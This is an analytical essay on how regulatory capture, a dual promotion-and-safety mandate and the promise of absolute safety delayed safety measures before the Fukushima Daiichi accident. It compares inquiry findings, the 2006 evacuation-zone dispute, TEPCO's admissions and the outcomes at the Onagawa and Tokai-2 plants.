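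In 2010 the regulators began to favour compulsory rules, in line with other countries. The power companies lobbied hard through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, to slow the change. NAIIC concluded that they wanted to avoid backfits that would interrupt the operation of existing reactors, and to reduce the risk of lawsuits. They had a strong legal position to protect. By Kingston's count, residents had brought 14 lawsuits over plant licences and won only two, both of which were overturned on appeal.

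NAIIC's most damaging example concerned a station blackout, in which a plant loses its normal and backup supplies of alternating current. The commission reported that NISA had told the companies they need not plan for one because it was so unlikely, and had then asked them to write a report explaining why they need not. NISA failed to respond to several requests for the evidence, so NAIIC had to use its legal powers to get it. Kingston dates a similar exchange over blackouts to 1993, eight years before NISA existed, so earlier regulators may also have deferred to the companies on this subject.

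### The staged public meetings

Between 2005 and 2007, the government held public meetings about plans to use fuel containing plutonium at several nuclear plants. In July 2011 two power companies revealed that NISA had asked them to influence these meetings.

Shikoku Electric admitted that NISA had asked it to bring residents to a meeting in Ikata in June 2006 and persuade them to speak in favour of the plan, according to the Japan Disasters Digital Archive's *Nuclear regulator asked utility to push nuclear power in public forum*. NISA made a similar request to Chubu Electric for a meeting about its Hamaoka plant in August 2007. Narioka and Sekiguchi (2011) reported in the Wall Street Journal that NISA also wanted Chubu to give people supportive questions to ask. Chubu encouraged people to attend but refused to supply the questions because it considered doing so inappropriate.

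METI appointed a committee of outsiders to investigate. The committee confirmed at least three such requests in its interim report, the third about the Genkai plant, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. Two of the requests came from the director of NISA's own public relations office. In its final report of September 2011, the committee also examined a meeting about earthquake safety at the Onagawa plant. Within days, METI disciplined staff, banned officials from making one-sided approaches to power companies, and promised a code of conduct for public meetings.

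Tetsunari Iida, who directed a sustainable energy institute, was not surprised. He told IEEE Spectrum, in *Japanese Nuclear Agency and Utilities Tried to Manipulate Public Opinion*, that everyone knew the authorities and power companies arranged meetings to reach conclusions they had already chosen. NISA's involvement was worse than the usual arranging of meetings because residents needed to know whether the new fuel was safe, and NISA was responsible for judging that. Its officials were helping the companies make the plan look popular. Naoto Kan, the prime minister, said the allegations called NISA's existence into question.

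These meetings also show that an outside review can miss such requests. In June 2007, IAEA reviewers invited by NISA examined the agency's public information work. They praised its communication with local communities as "well-structured" and said that its programme for managing relations with companies and the public reflected best practice. NISA had already made its requests about Genkai and Ikata by then, and the Hamaoka meeting took place two months later.

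### What the inquiries concluded

NAIIC, one of four major Japanese inquiries into the accident, was the first independent commission the Diet had set up. Its ten members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor and the head of a business association in Okuma. The Diet asked them to investigate the causes of the accident, the emergency response and the history of nuclear policy decisions, and to recommend reforms. They started work in December 2011 and reported in July 2012, after more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people.

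*Lessons From Fukushima* compares the four reports, and the table draws mainly on *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013).

| Inquiry | People or interviews | Main explanation for weak regulation |
|---|---|---|
| NAIIC, for the Diet | 1,167 people | Collusion, with regulators deferring to the power companies |
| Government commission | Almost 800 interviews | Too little staff, technical knowledge and authority |
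| Private commission | More than 300 people | Far fewer resources than the companies, unclear responsibilities and a belief in the safety myth |
| TEPCO | About 600 employees | The company's safety measures had passed government inspections, and NISA had not passed on American guidance |

NAIIC called the regulators' relationship with the power companies a typical example of regulatory capture and described the regulators' independence as "a mockery". The government's commission was much milder. It criticised NISA for preparing poorly for tsunamis and severe accidents, but found the government's preparations reasonable "to a certain extent" and did not discuss the close ties between officials and companies. Kingston therefore goes too far when he writes that all three outside inquiries found capture at the heart of the accident. The commission did, however, recommend separating the regulator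 from the promotion of nuclear power.

The private commission, which a think tank set up, reached findings closer to NAIIC's. It found that the ministries trained generalists who struggled to build technical knowledge, and that the duties of NISA and the NSC were so unclear that neither was properly accountable. Its weakness was that TEPCO's top executives refused to talk to it.

NAIIC had the best access, because it could obtain documents that NISA did not want to hand over, but not all of its members were neutral beforehand. One participant wrote in the newsletter of CNIC, an anti-nuclear group, that critics of nuclear power had always found NAIIC's main conclusions "completely obvious", and that internal government and company records had supplied the proof. The specific decisions that NAIIC documented are therefore more convincing than its general remarks about attitudes.

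### Was it capture?

Nobuo Ikeda, the president of a Japanese think tank, agrees in *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident “Made in Japan”?* that the power companies had captured the government, but he disputes NAIIC's use of radiation standards as an example. In its full Japanese report, NAIIC wrote that the companies wanted looser rules on radiation protection and tried to steer research and expert opinion in that direction. Ikeda replies that most radiation biologists already considered the international recommendations too strict, and that he knew of no researcher who had changed a scientific conclusion under pressure.

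His objection is partly right. The passage he translates describes what the companies wanted and attempted, which is lobbying. It becomes capture only if the regulator gives way. However, his point about the science does not show whether the regulator gave way. A regulator can adopt a scientifically sound rule because companies pressed for it, so we can infer little about who influenced the standards from how strict they are.

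NAIIC also used "capture" loosely in a more important way. The Japanese preface, which also appears in NAIIC's Japanese digest, traces capture to politicians, officials and businesses working together on a national policy during almost fifty years of one-party rule. The English preface blames Japanese culture instead. Elsewhere NAIIC says that TEPCO obeyed and relied on METI, but also used its friendly relations with regulators to weaken the rules. On this account, the government wanted nuclear power as much as the companies did, so the companies did not need to capture METI to make it promote reactors.

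The earthquake upgrades fit the ordinary meaning of capture best, because NISA knew what the plant needed and let the company put it off. The staged meetings are better evidence of the dual mandate, because NISA was trying to get companies to promote nuclear power, and Chubu Electric had more scruples about it than NISA did. The slow response to the falsified records could have come from deference or from a lack of people who could investigate without the company's help.

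One piece of evidence suggests that NISA was overbearing. The IAEA's reviewers had the impression that it "seems to direct and overrule" the companies instead of listening to them, and that it made many detailed decisions itself. This is compatible with the other evidence, because the reviewers also found that NISA concentrated on technical details of equipment, and an agency can be strict about those while avoiding conflict over expensive upgrades.

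NISA therefore lacked the kind of independence that mattered most, which was the willingness to insist on costly changes. "Capture" fairly describes some of its decisions but does not fully explain its weakness. Moving NISA out of METI would have ended the conflict between its duties, but would not have given it more engineers or the power to make existing plants meet new standards.

NAIIC also identified another motive for avoiding strict new rules. Regulators and companies had both assured the public that nuclear power was safe, so a strict new rule could embarrass them by implying that existing reactors were not safe enough. It could also help opponents in court. Similarly, when the NSC began revising its emergency guidelines in 2006, it feared that new protective measures would alarm people whom the authorities had repeatedly told not to worry.

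## How did the promise of complete safety hold back safety measures?

Nobuaki Terasaka, a director-general of NISA, told investigators after the accident that it had been hard to discuss risk with people who lived near nuclear plants. His officials avoided the phrase "absolutely safe", but they told residents who asked that of course the plant was safe. If the officials then mentioned a remaining risk, supporters of nuclear power asked why nobody had dealt with it yet, and opponents pointed out that they had heard something different before. His testimony appears in *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), a chapter of the government commission's final report.

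### How the mechanism works

Terasaka was describing one part of a longer process:

1. A company and the government tell a town that a nuclear plant is completely safe, because the town might otherwise refuse it.
2. Years later, an engineer or a regulator finds a weakness that a new wall, pump or rule would fix.
3. Announcing the fix implies that the plant was not completely safe before. Residents may take fright, opponents may use the admission in court, and the authorities may want the plant shut until the work is finished.
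4. Managers and officials therefore put the fix off.

*The myth of absolute safety* (Benedict, 2014) gives much the same account and adds that the process reinforces itself. When a hidden problem comes out, people feel betrayed and trust the industry less, so the industry makes even stronger promises.

Promising complete safety makes every safety improvement more expensive. Any company that builds a sea wall has to pay for construction, but one that has promised complete safety also risks a lawsuit and months of lost electricity sales, because building the wall suggests the plant wasn't completely safe. Given those risks, it is easy to keep postponing protection against a tsunami that may not come for centuries.

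This mechanism affects a manager who suspects a weakness and worries about how others will react when they hear of it. A manager who sincerely believes the safety myth, that a serious accident is impossible, sees no need for a sea wall and has nothing to hide. Neither manager builds the wall, so we need evidence of people's reasons to tell the two cases apart. In the table, we grade that evidence for six decisions.

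| Years | Decision | Evidence that fear of public reaction was a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | The NSC left severe-accident measures to the companies | Inferred |
| 1993 | The NSC kept a guideline that discounted long power cuts | Inferred |
| 2002–2011 | TEPCO added no more severe-accident measures | TEPCO admitted it in 2012 |
| 2003–2006 | The NSC did not endorse numerical safety goals | Researchers concluded it later |
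| 2006 | The NSC shelved international standards for emergency zones | NISA wrote it down at the time, as its own reason for objecting |
| 2008 | TEPCO postponed defences against a 15.7-metre tsunami | Mixed: TEPCO partly admitted it later, but the managers involved gave other reasons |

### The evacuation-zone dispute of 2006

In 2006 Japan's emergency guidelines covered only the area within 8 to 10 kilometres of a nuclear plant. The NSC had worked out that distance by assuming that the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor, would stay intact and leak only certain gases and iodine. It had not considered accidents in which the vessel failed or several reactors melted down together.

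The IAEA was then finishing new standards with two zones. Everyone in the inner zone, up to 5 kilometres from the plant, would leave as soon as operators saw signs of damage to the reactor core, if possible before any radioactive material escaped. In the outer zone, up to 30 kilometres away, the authorities would prepare plans, measure radiation after an accident and then decide who should leave or stay indoors.

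In March 2006 the NSC set up a working group to bring Japan's guidelines into line with the IAEA's. Asahi Shimbun's *NISA obstructed adoption of IAEA guidelines for nuclear accidents* describes the dispute using documents the newspaper obtained under disclosure laws. In late April NISA wrote to the NSC asking it to halt the discussion, "since it could cause confusion in society and increase anxiety among Japanese citizens". NISA also mentioned that the government might have to give more financial support under the new guidelines.

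Not everyone at NISA agreed. According to Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NISA boss opposed widening nuke plant emergency response zones*, a senior official told an internal meeting in May that Japan's emergency arrangements were "far behind international standards". Kenkichi Hirose, then head of NISA, wanted to keep the existing arrangements for at least another ten years or so. He noted that NISA relied on host areas' local governments in an emergency, so he may have been worried about upsetting them. On 25 May he had lunch with the NSC's commissioners. One of them, Shizuyo Kusumi, later recalled him saying "Don't wake a sleeping child", and asking why they wanted to stir up anxiety when the public finally felt reassured after the Tokaimura accident.

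The NSC refused to stop, and in June NISA called the NSC's secretariat "careless" for starting the review on its own. The working group resumed in August, and some of its experts still wanted to find a way to adopt the 30-kilometre zone. In November members said the existing guidelines were adequate, and the NSC shelved the new zones.

NISA had technical objections too. It argued that a large release of radioactive material was extremely unlikely in Japan and would not last long, so nobody within 5 kilometres would need to leave immediately. But it also warned in a letter that people living near plants would have to think about moving, and that the public would conclude that existing measures were not good enough. This last objection is an example of the third step of the mechanism.

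The government commission found that the working group had argued mainly about the 5-kilometre zone and had rarely discussed a 30-kilometre evacuation zone, although press reports in 2012 gave the impression that NISA had blocked the larger one. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Gov't nuclear commission failed to expand antidisaster zone in 2006* (2011), a news agency report based on the minutes, also records that the NSC's secretariat said the existing zone had "sufficient leeway" and that no member asked to widen it. If the dispute was mostly about the 5-kilometre zone, the fear of alarming people is even more striking, because that zone lay entirely inside the area that Japan already planned for. The new part was telling residents that a reactor might fail too quickly for anyone to wait for measurements.

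The NSC made the final decision, and its reasons are less clear. When the NSC released NISA's emails, The Japan Times concluded that NISA's repeated complaints had apparently caused the NSC's inaction. But the NSC did not accept that frightening residents was a sound reason to drop the zone. It said that Japan first needed something like the American system, in which plant operators classify an emergency by its severity, and that local drills already included early evacuation. NAIIC, by contrast, thought the NSC had been afraid of causing alarm. NISA's fear is well documented, but its influence on the NSC has to be inferred from the sequence of events.

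What residents would accept affected the drills. In drills held between 2000 and 2006, people within 1 to 3 kilometres of the plant practised leaving before any radioactive release. A member of the working group told the government commission that residents would not have agreed to a scenario in which they left after a release.

At 9.23 p.m. on 11 March 2011 the government ordered people within 3 kilometres of Fukushima Daiichi to leave. It extended the order to 20 kilometres the next day, and on 15 March it told people between 20 and 30 kilometres away to stay indoors. The Asahi Shimbun argued that under the IAEA's standards everyone within 30 kilometres would have received instructions on the first day and could have taken iodine to protect their thyroid glands. This is probably an overstatement, because the IAEA intended the outer zone for planning and measurement and did not require an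 automatic order. A stronger criticism is that many municipalities had based their emergency plans on the NSC's guidelines, under which no protective measures were necessary outside the 8-to-10-kilometre zone even in an inconceivable disaster.

Other public bodies shared NISA's fear. After an earthquake caused a fire at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, NISA drafted guidance on preparing for a nuclear accident that coincided with a natural disaster. Other national agencies and local governments criticised the draft, and in October 2010 NISA decided to rely on the existing arrangements. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* (2021), a sociological study, quotes the reason given, that a review "might fuel unrest and misunderstanding of local residents". NISA raised the subject with the Cabinet Office again on 8 March 2011, three days before the earthquake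 that led to the Fukushima disaster.

### What TEPCO admitted in 2012

TEPCO did make some preparations for severe accidents. Between 1994 and 2002, it fitted vents to relieve pressure in the containment vessels and installed cables that let one reactor draw power from a neighbouring one. It then stopped adding measures, while American and European companies continued.

In its first account of the accident, in June 2012, TEPCO maintained that its employees could not possibly have imagined such a tsunami. Critics called this self-justification. By then the government held most of TEPCO's capital, and in September the company set up a task force to reexamine the accident. Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, describes fierce resistance from the corporate planning and corporate affairs departments, which thought that admitting any human failure would mean "selling out" former executives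 who might have to defend themselves in court.

The task force presented its first findings on 12 October. In TEPCO's *Fundamental Policy for the Reform of TEPCO Nuclear Power Organization* (2012), it listed the likely reasons why the company had added nothing after 2002. Three of them concerned people outside the company:

- Admitting that new measures were necessary could have helped opponents in court.
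- New measures could "exacerbate siting community and public anxiety and add momentum to anti-nuclear movements".
- TEPCO might have had to shut its plants until the measures were in place.

In December the task force went further in TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), which acknowledged that if the company had accepted the need for severe-accident measures, it would have struggled to explain that its existing plants were "completely safe". The final version, TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), applied this reasoning to the whole industry, attributing the trade association's lobbying against compulsory rules partly to a lawsuit in which opponents were trying to cancel the Ikata plant's permit.

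TEPCO also blamed the cost of new measures and managers' preoccupation with keeping reactors running as much of the year as possible. Staff had too much quality-assurance paperwork, and engineers were not good at devising quick, cheap improvements. The task force formally identified overconfidence as the root cause, because the company had convinced itself that a complete loss of power was too unlikely to require further precautions.

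In December 1999, a flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France got past the protective walls and knocked out power. TEPCO's staff examined why the walls had failed and decided that Japanese plants had better protection, but did not ask what they would do if water got in anyway. The 2013 report gives three reasons for this. More measures would have cost money and created work, and admitting that an accident could exceed the plant's design might have led to a long shutdown or the loss of TEPCO's permit.

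TEPCO's admissions are believable because they embarrassed the company and powerful people inside it opposed them. But the task force was writing after the accident and also wanted to win back public trust. Lawsuits and protesters are more comfortable explanations for TEPCO than saving money, since they shift part of the blame outside the company. Okuyama also notes that TEPCO's self-examinations almost entirely left out the most important management decision on tsunamis, which became public only through criminal trials. NISA's 2006 letter is stronger evidence than TEPCO's admissions, because an official wrote it five years before the accident and had no failure to explain.

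Fear of the public's reaction does not explain every missing measure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing a large part of the site to fire or explosion. TEPCO never adopted similar measures. The order was secret, and when American officials briefed NISA on the subject in 2008, they did not allow anyone to take notes. NISA's officials told the government commission that they had thought terrorism less likely in Japan and had been short of staff, but they did not mention public anxiety.

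By its own account, TEPCO was complacent about its reactors, but it expected lawsuits, protests and a shutdown if it announced a safety measure such as a new pump. The polls suggest that this expectation was reasonable. The documents therefore support a version of the claim under test in which people's consent depended on a promise of complete safety that officials and companies were afraid to be seen breaking. They don't support the simplest version, in which promotion made the public so content that nobody demanded better safety.

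### Voluntary measures and the 30-minute power cut

In May 1992 the NSC formally encouraged companies to prepare for severe accidents but did not require them to. In July MITI asked them to draw up plans, and the work remained voluntary until after the Fukushima accident.

There is little direct evidence that the NSC chose a voluntary approach to protect the promise of safety. *Proposal Strategy and Policy on Nuclear Safety for No-More Severe Accidents* (2021), written by a committee of nuclear scientists and engineers and first published in Japanese in 2013, mentions that some people think the emphasis on absolute safety got in the way of proper planning, but that opinion was formed after the accident. A voluntary approach clearly benefited the companies, because they could present vents and cables as extras added to a plant that was already safe. But this doesn't show that the NSC had that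 benefit in mind.

There is better evidence about why the NSC did not revisit the decision. In October 2008 it held a meeting with outside experts about the accident plans for a new reactor at Tomari. The experts thought the government should write guidance on such plans, and that the plans should cover earthquakes as well as faults inside the plant. The group never met again. The NSC's chairman at the time, Atsuyuki Suzuki, told the government commission that no more new reactors were due and that his staff were busy with earthquake checks.

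He also gave a reason that had more to do with the public, saying it was impossible to escape "the typically Japanese reality that priority should be placed on local sentiment". Winning local approval for a reactor took at least ten years, and technology improved in the meantime. If regulators then wanted the newer technology, they might have to tell residents something different from what they had said at the start, which became more awkward the longer approval took.

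When the regulators did turn towards compulsory rules in 2010, they moved slowly. NISA planned to open the discussion to the public at a working group on 18 March 2011.

The guideline on power cuts is a weaker case. Under the NSC's design rules, a plant had to be able to cool its reactor during a short station blackout, which in practice meant about 30 minutes. The official commentary said designers need not consider a longer one, because somebody would repair a power line or start an emergency generator. During a review by an NSC working group, which reported in 1993, officials asked the power companies themselves to justify the 30 minutes. Kansai Electric said it could find no firm basis for the figure. TEPCO thought it acceptable as long as plants did not reduce their safety margins.

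The working group kept the rule on the grounds that Japan's grid and generators were very reliable. It also found that plants could last at least five hours. TEPCO's suppliers had calculated that its reactors would have to last four hours under the American rule and could last eight. A four-hour requirement would have cost TEPCO little, so expense is not a good explanation for keeping the 30-minute rule. Reluctance to admit the old figure was too low is a possible explanation, but the government commission found no sign of it in these exchanges. The working group may simply have trusted the grid. It never discussed what an earthquake or a flood might do to the power supply.

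### The safety goals that the NSC never endorsed

A safety goal is a number that defines how safe is safe enough. In September 2000 the NSC set up a special committee to choose one for Japan, and its members included social scientists and representatives of consumers and trade unions. In December 2003 the committee proposed that nuclear power should raise a person's risk of death by no more than about one in a million a year. In January 2006 it added two targets for reactors: the chance of core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of containment failure below 1 in 100,000 a year.

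These numbers sound tiny, but Japan had 54 reactors. If each had only just met the target for core damage, the country could have expected:

54 × 0.0001 = 0.0054 accidents a year, or about one every 185 years

Over 40 years, that is nearly a one in five chance of at least one damaged core. The target was an upper limit, and the industry calculated that its reactors were 100 to 1,000 times safer. Still, no official could have endorsed the target and also told a town that an accident would definitely not happen.

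The NSC received the committee's reports but never officially endorsed the goals. *Structural Ignorance of Expertise in Nuclear Safety Controversies* cites earlier research by Sugawara and Inamura, who found that the NSC avoided a clear endorsement because nuclear experts and practitioners feared how the public would react if they admitted to any risk of death. Researchers reached this conclusion afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than a letter from the time. Even the special committee's first chairman, Shunsuke Kondo, told the government commission that he did not understand why the NSC had given the goals so little priority.

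Kondo recalled that some people reacted to the idea of safety goals by telling him they could not tolerate a serious accident unless it was as unlikely as a gigantic meteorite hitting Tokyo, which experts put at 1 in 100 million a year. American regulators had faced similar hostility. They heard 124 statements at public meetings on their own draft goals in 1982, and many speakers dismissed the goals as window dressing. The regulators published the goals anyway in 1986. Public hostility therefore did not make it impossible to adopt safety goals, although American regulators may have had less to take back from earlier promises.

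Japan's nuclear experts used the draft goals to reassure people, although they did not endorse them. They compared the goals with the much lower risks that the industry had calculated and concluded that the plants were already safe enough. But those calculations mostly covered faults inside a plant, such as a broken pipe, and many specialists already suspected that earthquakes and other outside events were the greater danger in Japan.

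Kondo had intended the companies to include such events in a second round of safety reviews, ten years after the first. In 2003 NISA made the reviews compulsory but left the risk calculations voluntary and stopped asking experts to check them. *Structural Ignorance* interprets the failure to study outside events as a way of avoiding "uncomfortable knowledge", since a bad result would have undermined what the industry had been telling the public. Kondo's explanation was that NISA was completely preoccupied with restoring its credibility after the scandal over TEPCO's falsified records. Only his explanation is backed by testimony, but both could be true, since busy officials might also have been glad to postpone the work most likely to cause trouble.

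### The 15.7-metre estimate

Fukushima Daiichi stood about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO originally designed it for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the highest on record in the area, and increased the design height to 5.7 metres in 2002 after the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new calculation method. TEPCO also raised some pumps and made buildings more watertight, so the promise of safety did not prevent every improvement. In July 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that an earthquake of about magnitude 8 could cause a tsunami anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima.

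After the NSC tightened its earthquake guide in 2006, TEPCO had to check its plants against tsunamis too. Its civil engineers decided to use the government body's warning, and in the spring of 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The engineers began studying a breakwater and a sea wall. The company estimated that a wall would cost tens of billions of yen.

On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the second most senior executive in the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question and to keep the old figure until the society answered. Okuyama reconstructs the meeting from court records. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami group, testified that he "lost heart", and another manager, Toshiaki Sakai, saw the decision as buying time. In 2009 TEPCO rejected the engineers' proposal for a team from several departments to work on defences.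 It set up a working group only in August 2010, after the person coordinating the work warned that waiting for the society would cause more delay.

The managers' main explanation was that they did not believe the number. Kazuhiko Yamashita, the department's second in command, told prosecutors that he felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with it and thought it unrealistic to build for such a wave. His superior, Masao Yoshida, said that academics could call such a tsunami possible, but that this was not a basis for designing anything. Their doubts had some scientific support, because seismologists disagreed about whether this kind of earthquake could happen off Fukushima. But their own engineers knew of no technical grounds for rejecting the warning, and believed that the new guide required them to act on it.

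TEPCO had also estimated the chance of a tsunami higher than the 5.7 metres the plant was designed for at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and concluded that the risk was not high. The NSC's draft goals allowed about the same probability of core damage from all causes combined. Not every tsunami above the design height would have damaged a reactor, but if the NSC had adopted the goals, TEPCO would have found it harder to treat its estimate as reassuring.

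There is some evidence that fear of public reaction also played a part. Benedict, drawing on the private commission's report, writes that a manager responsible for siting plants thought a wall would spoil the scenery and might lead local people to question the plant's operations. TEPCO admitted in 2013 that its design staff had assumed that acknowledging any need for tsunami defences would imply the plant was currently unsafe. It added that managers had preferred a study by the Society of Civil Engineers partly because the public would find it easier to accept than the company's own figures.

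Benedict treats worry about questions from local people as the reason TEPCO built nothing. The court evidence does not fully support this, because Yamashita and Yoshida talked about the estimate itself, and a wall on that scale would have been expensive whatever the neighbours thought. In October 2012 the task force had described a narrower fear, that disclosing the tsunami studies would bring an immediate shutdown. Fear of the public therefore explains TEPCO's reluctance to talk about the estimate better than it explains Muto's decision to wait.

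## Would oversight have failed without the promotion?

Sakae Muto had reasons to put off building a sea wall that were unrelated to public opinion, including its cost. If those reasons were enough, TEPCO might have left Fukushima Daiichi unprotected even if nobody had promoted nuclear power in Japan. Comparisons with other companies and countries can help test this, because the rival explanations lead to different predictions.

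| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ministry design and long one-party rule | Better oversight where courts, legislators or a separate agency can overrule the promoters |
| Industry money and careers | The weakest protection at the largest and best-connected companies |
| Technical error about tsunamis | Outside experts making the same mistake, and few clear warnings |
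| Company culture | Different results at companies with the same regulator |
| Promotion | Similar gaps in other countries that promoted nuclear power, and delays to the measures that the public would notice most |

### Why Onagawa survived

Tohoku Electric's plant at Onagawa was 123 kilometres from the epicentre, 60 kilometres closer than Fukushima Daiichi. *Successful Cold Shutdown of Onagawa* (Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata, 2014) reports that the plant experienced the highest ground acceleration of any plant and a tsunami comparable to the one at Fukushima. All three reactors still shut down and cooled safely.

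Tohoku Electric and TEPCO both answered to NISA, in a country whose government promised that reactors were safe. Ryu and Meshkati (2014), in *Why You Haven’t Heard About Onagawa Nuclear Power Station*, therefore attribute the different outcomes at Onagawa and Fukushima Daiichi to company culture. They credit Yanosuke Hirai, Tohoku Electric's vice-president from 1960 to 1975, who insisted on protection against natural disasters when colleagues disagreed. *Learning from non-failure of Onagawa nuclear power station* (2020) also attributes Onagawa's survival to safety cultures that developed over the plant's lifetime, including one specific to tsunamis.

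The company's own engineers give a less heroic account. In *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, Sasagawa and Hirata (2012) write that Tohoku Electric first estimated the likely tsunami at about 3 metres, almost the same as TEPCO's 3.1. A comparative study had already suggested putting the site about 15 metres above the sea, and the company asked a committee of nine experts whether that was safe. The experts warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 and 1611, might produce a higher wave than the more recent ones, but agreed that 15 metres was enough.

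TEPCO cut a 35-metre bluff down to 10 metres. *Contesting Fukushima* (Kingston, 2022) says it did this to save money on construction and on running the seawater pumps. The two companies' first estimates were nearly identical, but TEPCO left itself a margin of about 7 metres, while the other company left almost 12.

Onagawa needed nearly all of its margin. The site was 14.8 metres high, the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, and the water reached about 13 metres:

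14.8 − 1 − 13 = 0.8 metres to spare

Some water still got into a basement of the second reactor building through a seawater channel. The plant also kept one of its five outside power lines, whereas Fukushima Daiichi lost all its lines.

Tohoku Electric kept checking its tsunami estimates. Its staff looked for traces of the 869 tsunami on the Sendai plain while planning the second reactor at Onagawa, and the company raised its estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002. But every new figure was below the site's ground level. Tohoku Electric could accept the higher estimates without building a wall or telling residents that the plant had been unsafe, while TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate of 2008 would have required both. The original choice of ground level mattered so much at Onagawa that the plant's record doesn't show whether Tohoku Electric would have behaved better in TEPCO's position.

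Ryu and Meshkati also blame TEPCO's complacency on its monopoly, but Tohoku Electric had a regional monopoly too.

The Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles south of Fukushima, is a better test of whether a company could improve an existing reactor. Its owner, the Japan Atomic Power Company, was still building a wall around two pits that held seawater pumps, and sealing the gaps where pipes entered, when the tsunami arrived. Water got into the unfinished pit and disabled a pump that cooled one of the plant's three emergency generators, so operators had to shut that generator down. The sealed pit stayed dry, and the other two generators still had cooling. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012) concludes that without this work the plant would almost certainly have lost all three.

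A company that wanted to make such improvements could therefore find a way, despite the promise of safety. A regulator is supposed to ensure that safety doesn't depend on which company owns the plant, and NISA did not do that.

### How Japan compared with other countries

Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti (2013), in *The Fukushima disaster and Japan's nuclear plant vulnerability in comparative perspective*, identified three things that mattered early in the crisis at the Japanese plants hit by the tsunami: the plant's elevation, the height of its sea wall, and where its backup generators were and whether they were waterproof. They then collected the same information for 89 coastal nuclear plants worldwide and compared it with the heights of past waves nearby.

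Japanese plants were relatively unprotected by international standards, which suggests that something about Japan was at fault. But protection also varied considerably within Japan. Older plants and those owned by the largest companies were particularly exposed, and a national belief in complete safety can't explain that variation.

The result for large companies fits the explanation based on money and careers, since TEPCO had more influence over METI than a small company did. But the age of the plants could also explain it. TEPCO's first reactor started up in 1971 and Tohoku Electric's in 1984, when engineers knew more about tsunamis. The United States had the second-largest number of inadequately protected plants in the data, although its regulator had been separate from promotion since 1975. American plants may even look safer than they are, because written records of big waves go back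 only about 350 years in the United States, compared with about 2,000 in East Asia.

Acton and Hibbs compared Japanese practice with international standards and interviewed experts in Japan and abroad. They found three main failings:

- TEPCO and NISA paid too little attention to old tsunamis. One catalogue lists 12 in and around Japan since 1498 that were more than 10 metres high.
- TEPCO's computer modelling was inadequate. It apparently left out the detailed layout of the plant, and the Japanese method ignored the force of the water and the debris it carried.
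- NISA did not check the work. A senior official confirmed that it had "neither commissioned nor reviewed" studies of how high a tsunami might climb at Fukushima Daiichi.

The IAEA called for computer modelling of tsunamis in 1983. The NSC's 1990 design guide did not mention tsunamis by name, and the commission first did so in 2006, in a guide on earthquakes. In February 2011, NISA reviewed the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi and allowed it to run for another ten years. The review concentrated on ageing equipment and did not reconsider the tsunami risk.

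France's experience suggests that promotion does not necessarily weaken a regulator. The French government had promoted nuclear power for decades, and the state-controlled company Electricité de France ran all the reactors. Yet after the flood at Blayais in 1999, French regulators ordered all 19 nuclear stations to reassess their defences. Every station had to waterproof the rooms that held emergency equipment, and some had to raise their dikes. The work took seven years and cost 110 million euros, an average of less than 6 million per station. By comparison, TEPCO's sea wall would have cost about a billion dollars, according to Kingston.

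The comparison is not quite fair to Japan, because French regulators were responding to a flood at one of their own plants and did not have to plan for a 15-metre tsunami. They had also left gaps, since almost no French reactor had a second way to remove heat if it lost its river or seawater supply. But the French programme included the kind of waterproofing that might have protected Fukushima's generators, and it did not require anyone to predict the tsunami correctly.

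Acton and Hibbs do not attribute Japan's failings to a single cause. They list the regulator's lack of independence, the industry's preoccupation with earthquakes and its reluctance to listen to outsiders, and suggest that the most important cause may have been the belief that a severe accident was impossible. That belief should have weakened earthquake protection as much as tsunami protection, yet Acton and Hibbs thought Japan's earthquake rules were robust, although TEPCO had put off earthquake reinforcements as well. Tsunamis were probably neglected partly because no tsunami specialist helped to draft the tsunami clauses of the 2006 guide.

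### Would a government order have prevented the accident?

The technical-error explanation has some support. In January 2011 the government's earthquake research body repeated its forecast that a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Miyagi was 99 per cent likely within 30 years. The actual earthquake was magnitude 9. The tsunami was about 6 metres high out at sea, but waves reflected from the coast raised it to 13 metres at Fukushima Daiichi and 9 metres at TEPCO's other plant, 12 kilometres away.

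About 3,700 evacuees and other residents sued the government for failing to make TEPCO protect the plant, and on 17 June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled against them by three votes to one. The majority reasoned that if the ministry had given an order based on the 2002 earthquake warning, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall designed for the tsunami it later calculated. The real tsunami was much bigger and also came over the eastern side of the site, where such a wall would not have kept it out. The majority concluded that the plant would probably have flooded anyway, so it did not have to decide whether the government should have foreseen the danger.

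Justice Mamoru Miura dissented. He thought the ministry should have acted on the warning, and that a proper order would have made TEPCO waterproof the buildings as well as build a wall, because the wall would take years to build and might not be high enough. In his view, these measures would have prevented the accident.

The majority considered what TEPCO would have done under a regulator that followed the Japanese practice of the time, which relied on keeping water off the site. Miura imagined a regulator that would have asked what would happen if water got in, as French regulators did after Blayais. The sealed pit at Tokai-2 is some evidence for his view, although sealing a pump pit against a smaller flood is easier than sealing whole turbine buildings. The ruling shows that one late order might not have been enough, but it doesn't show that good oversight over many years would have failed.

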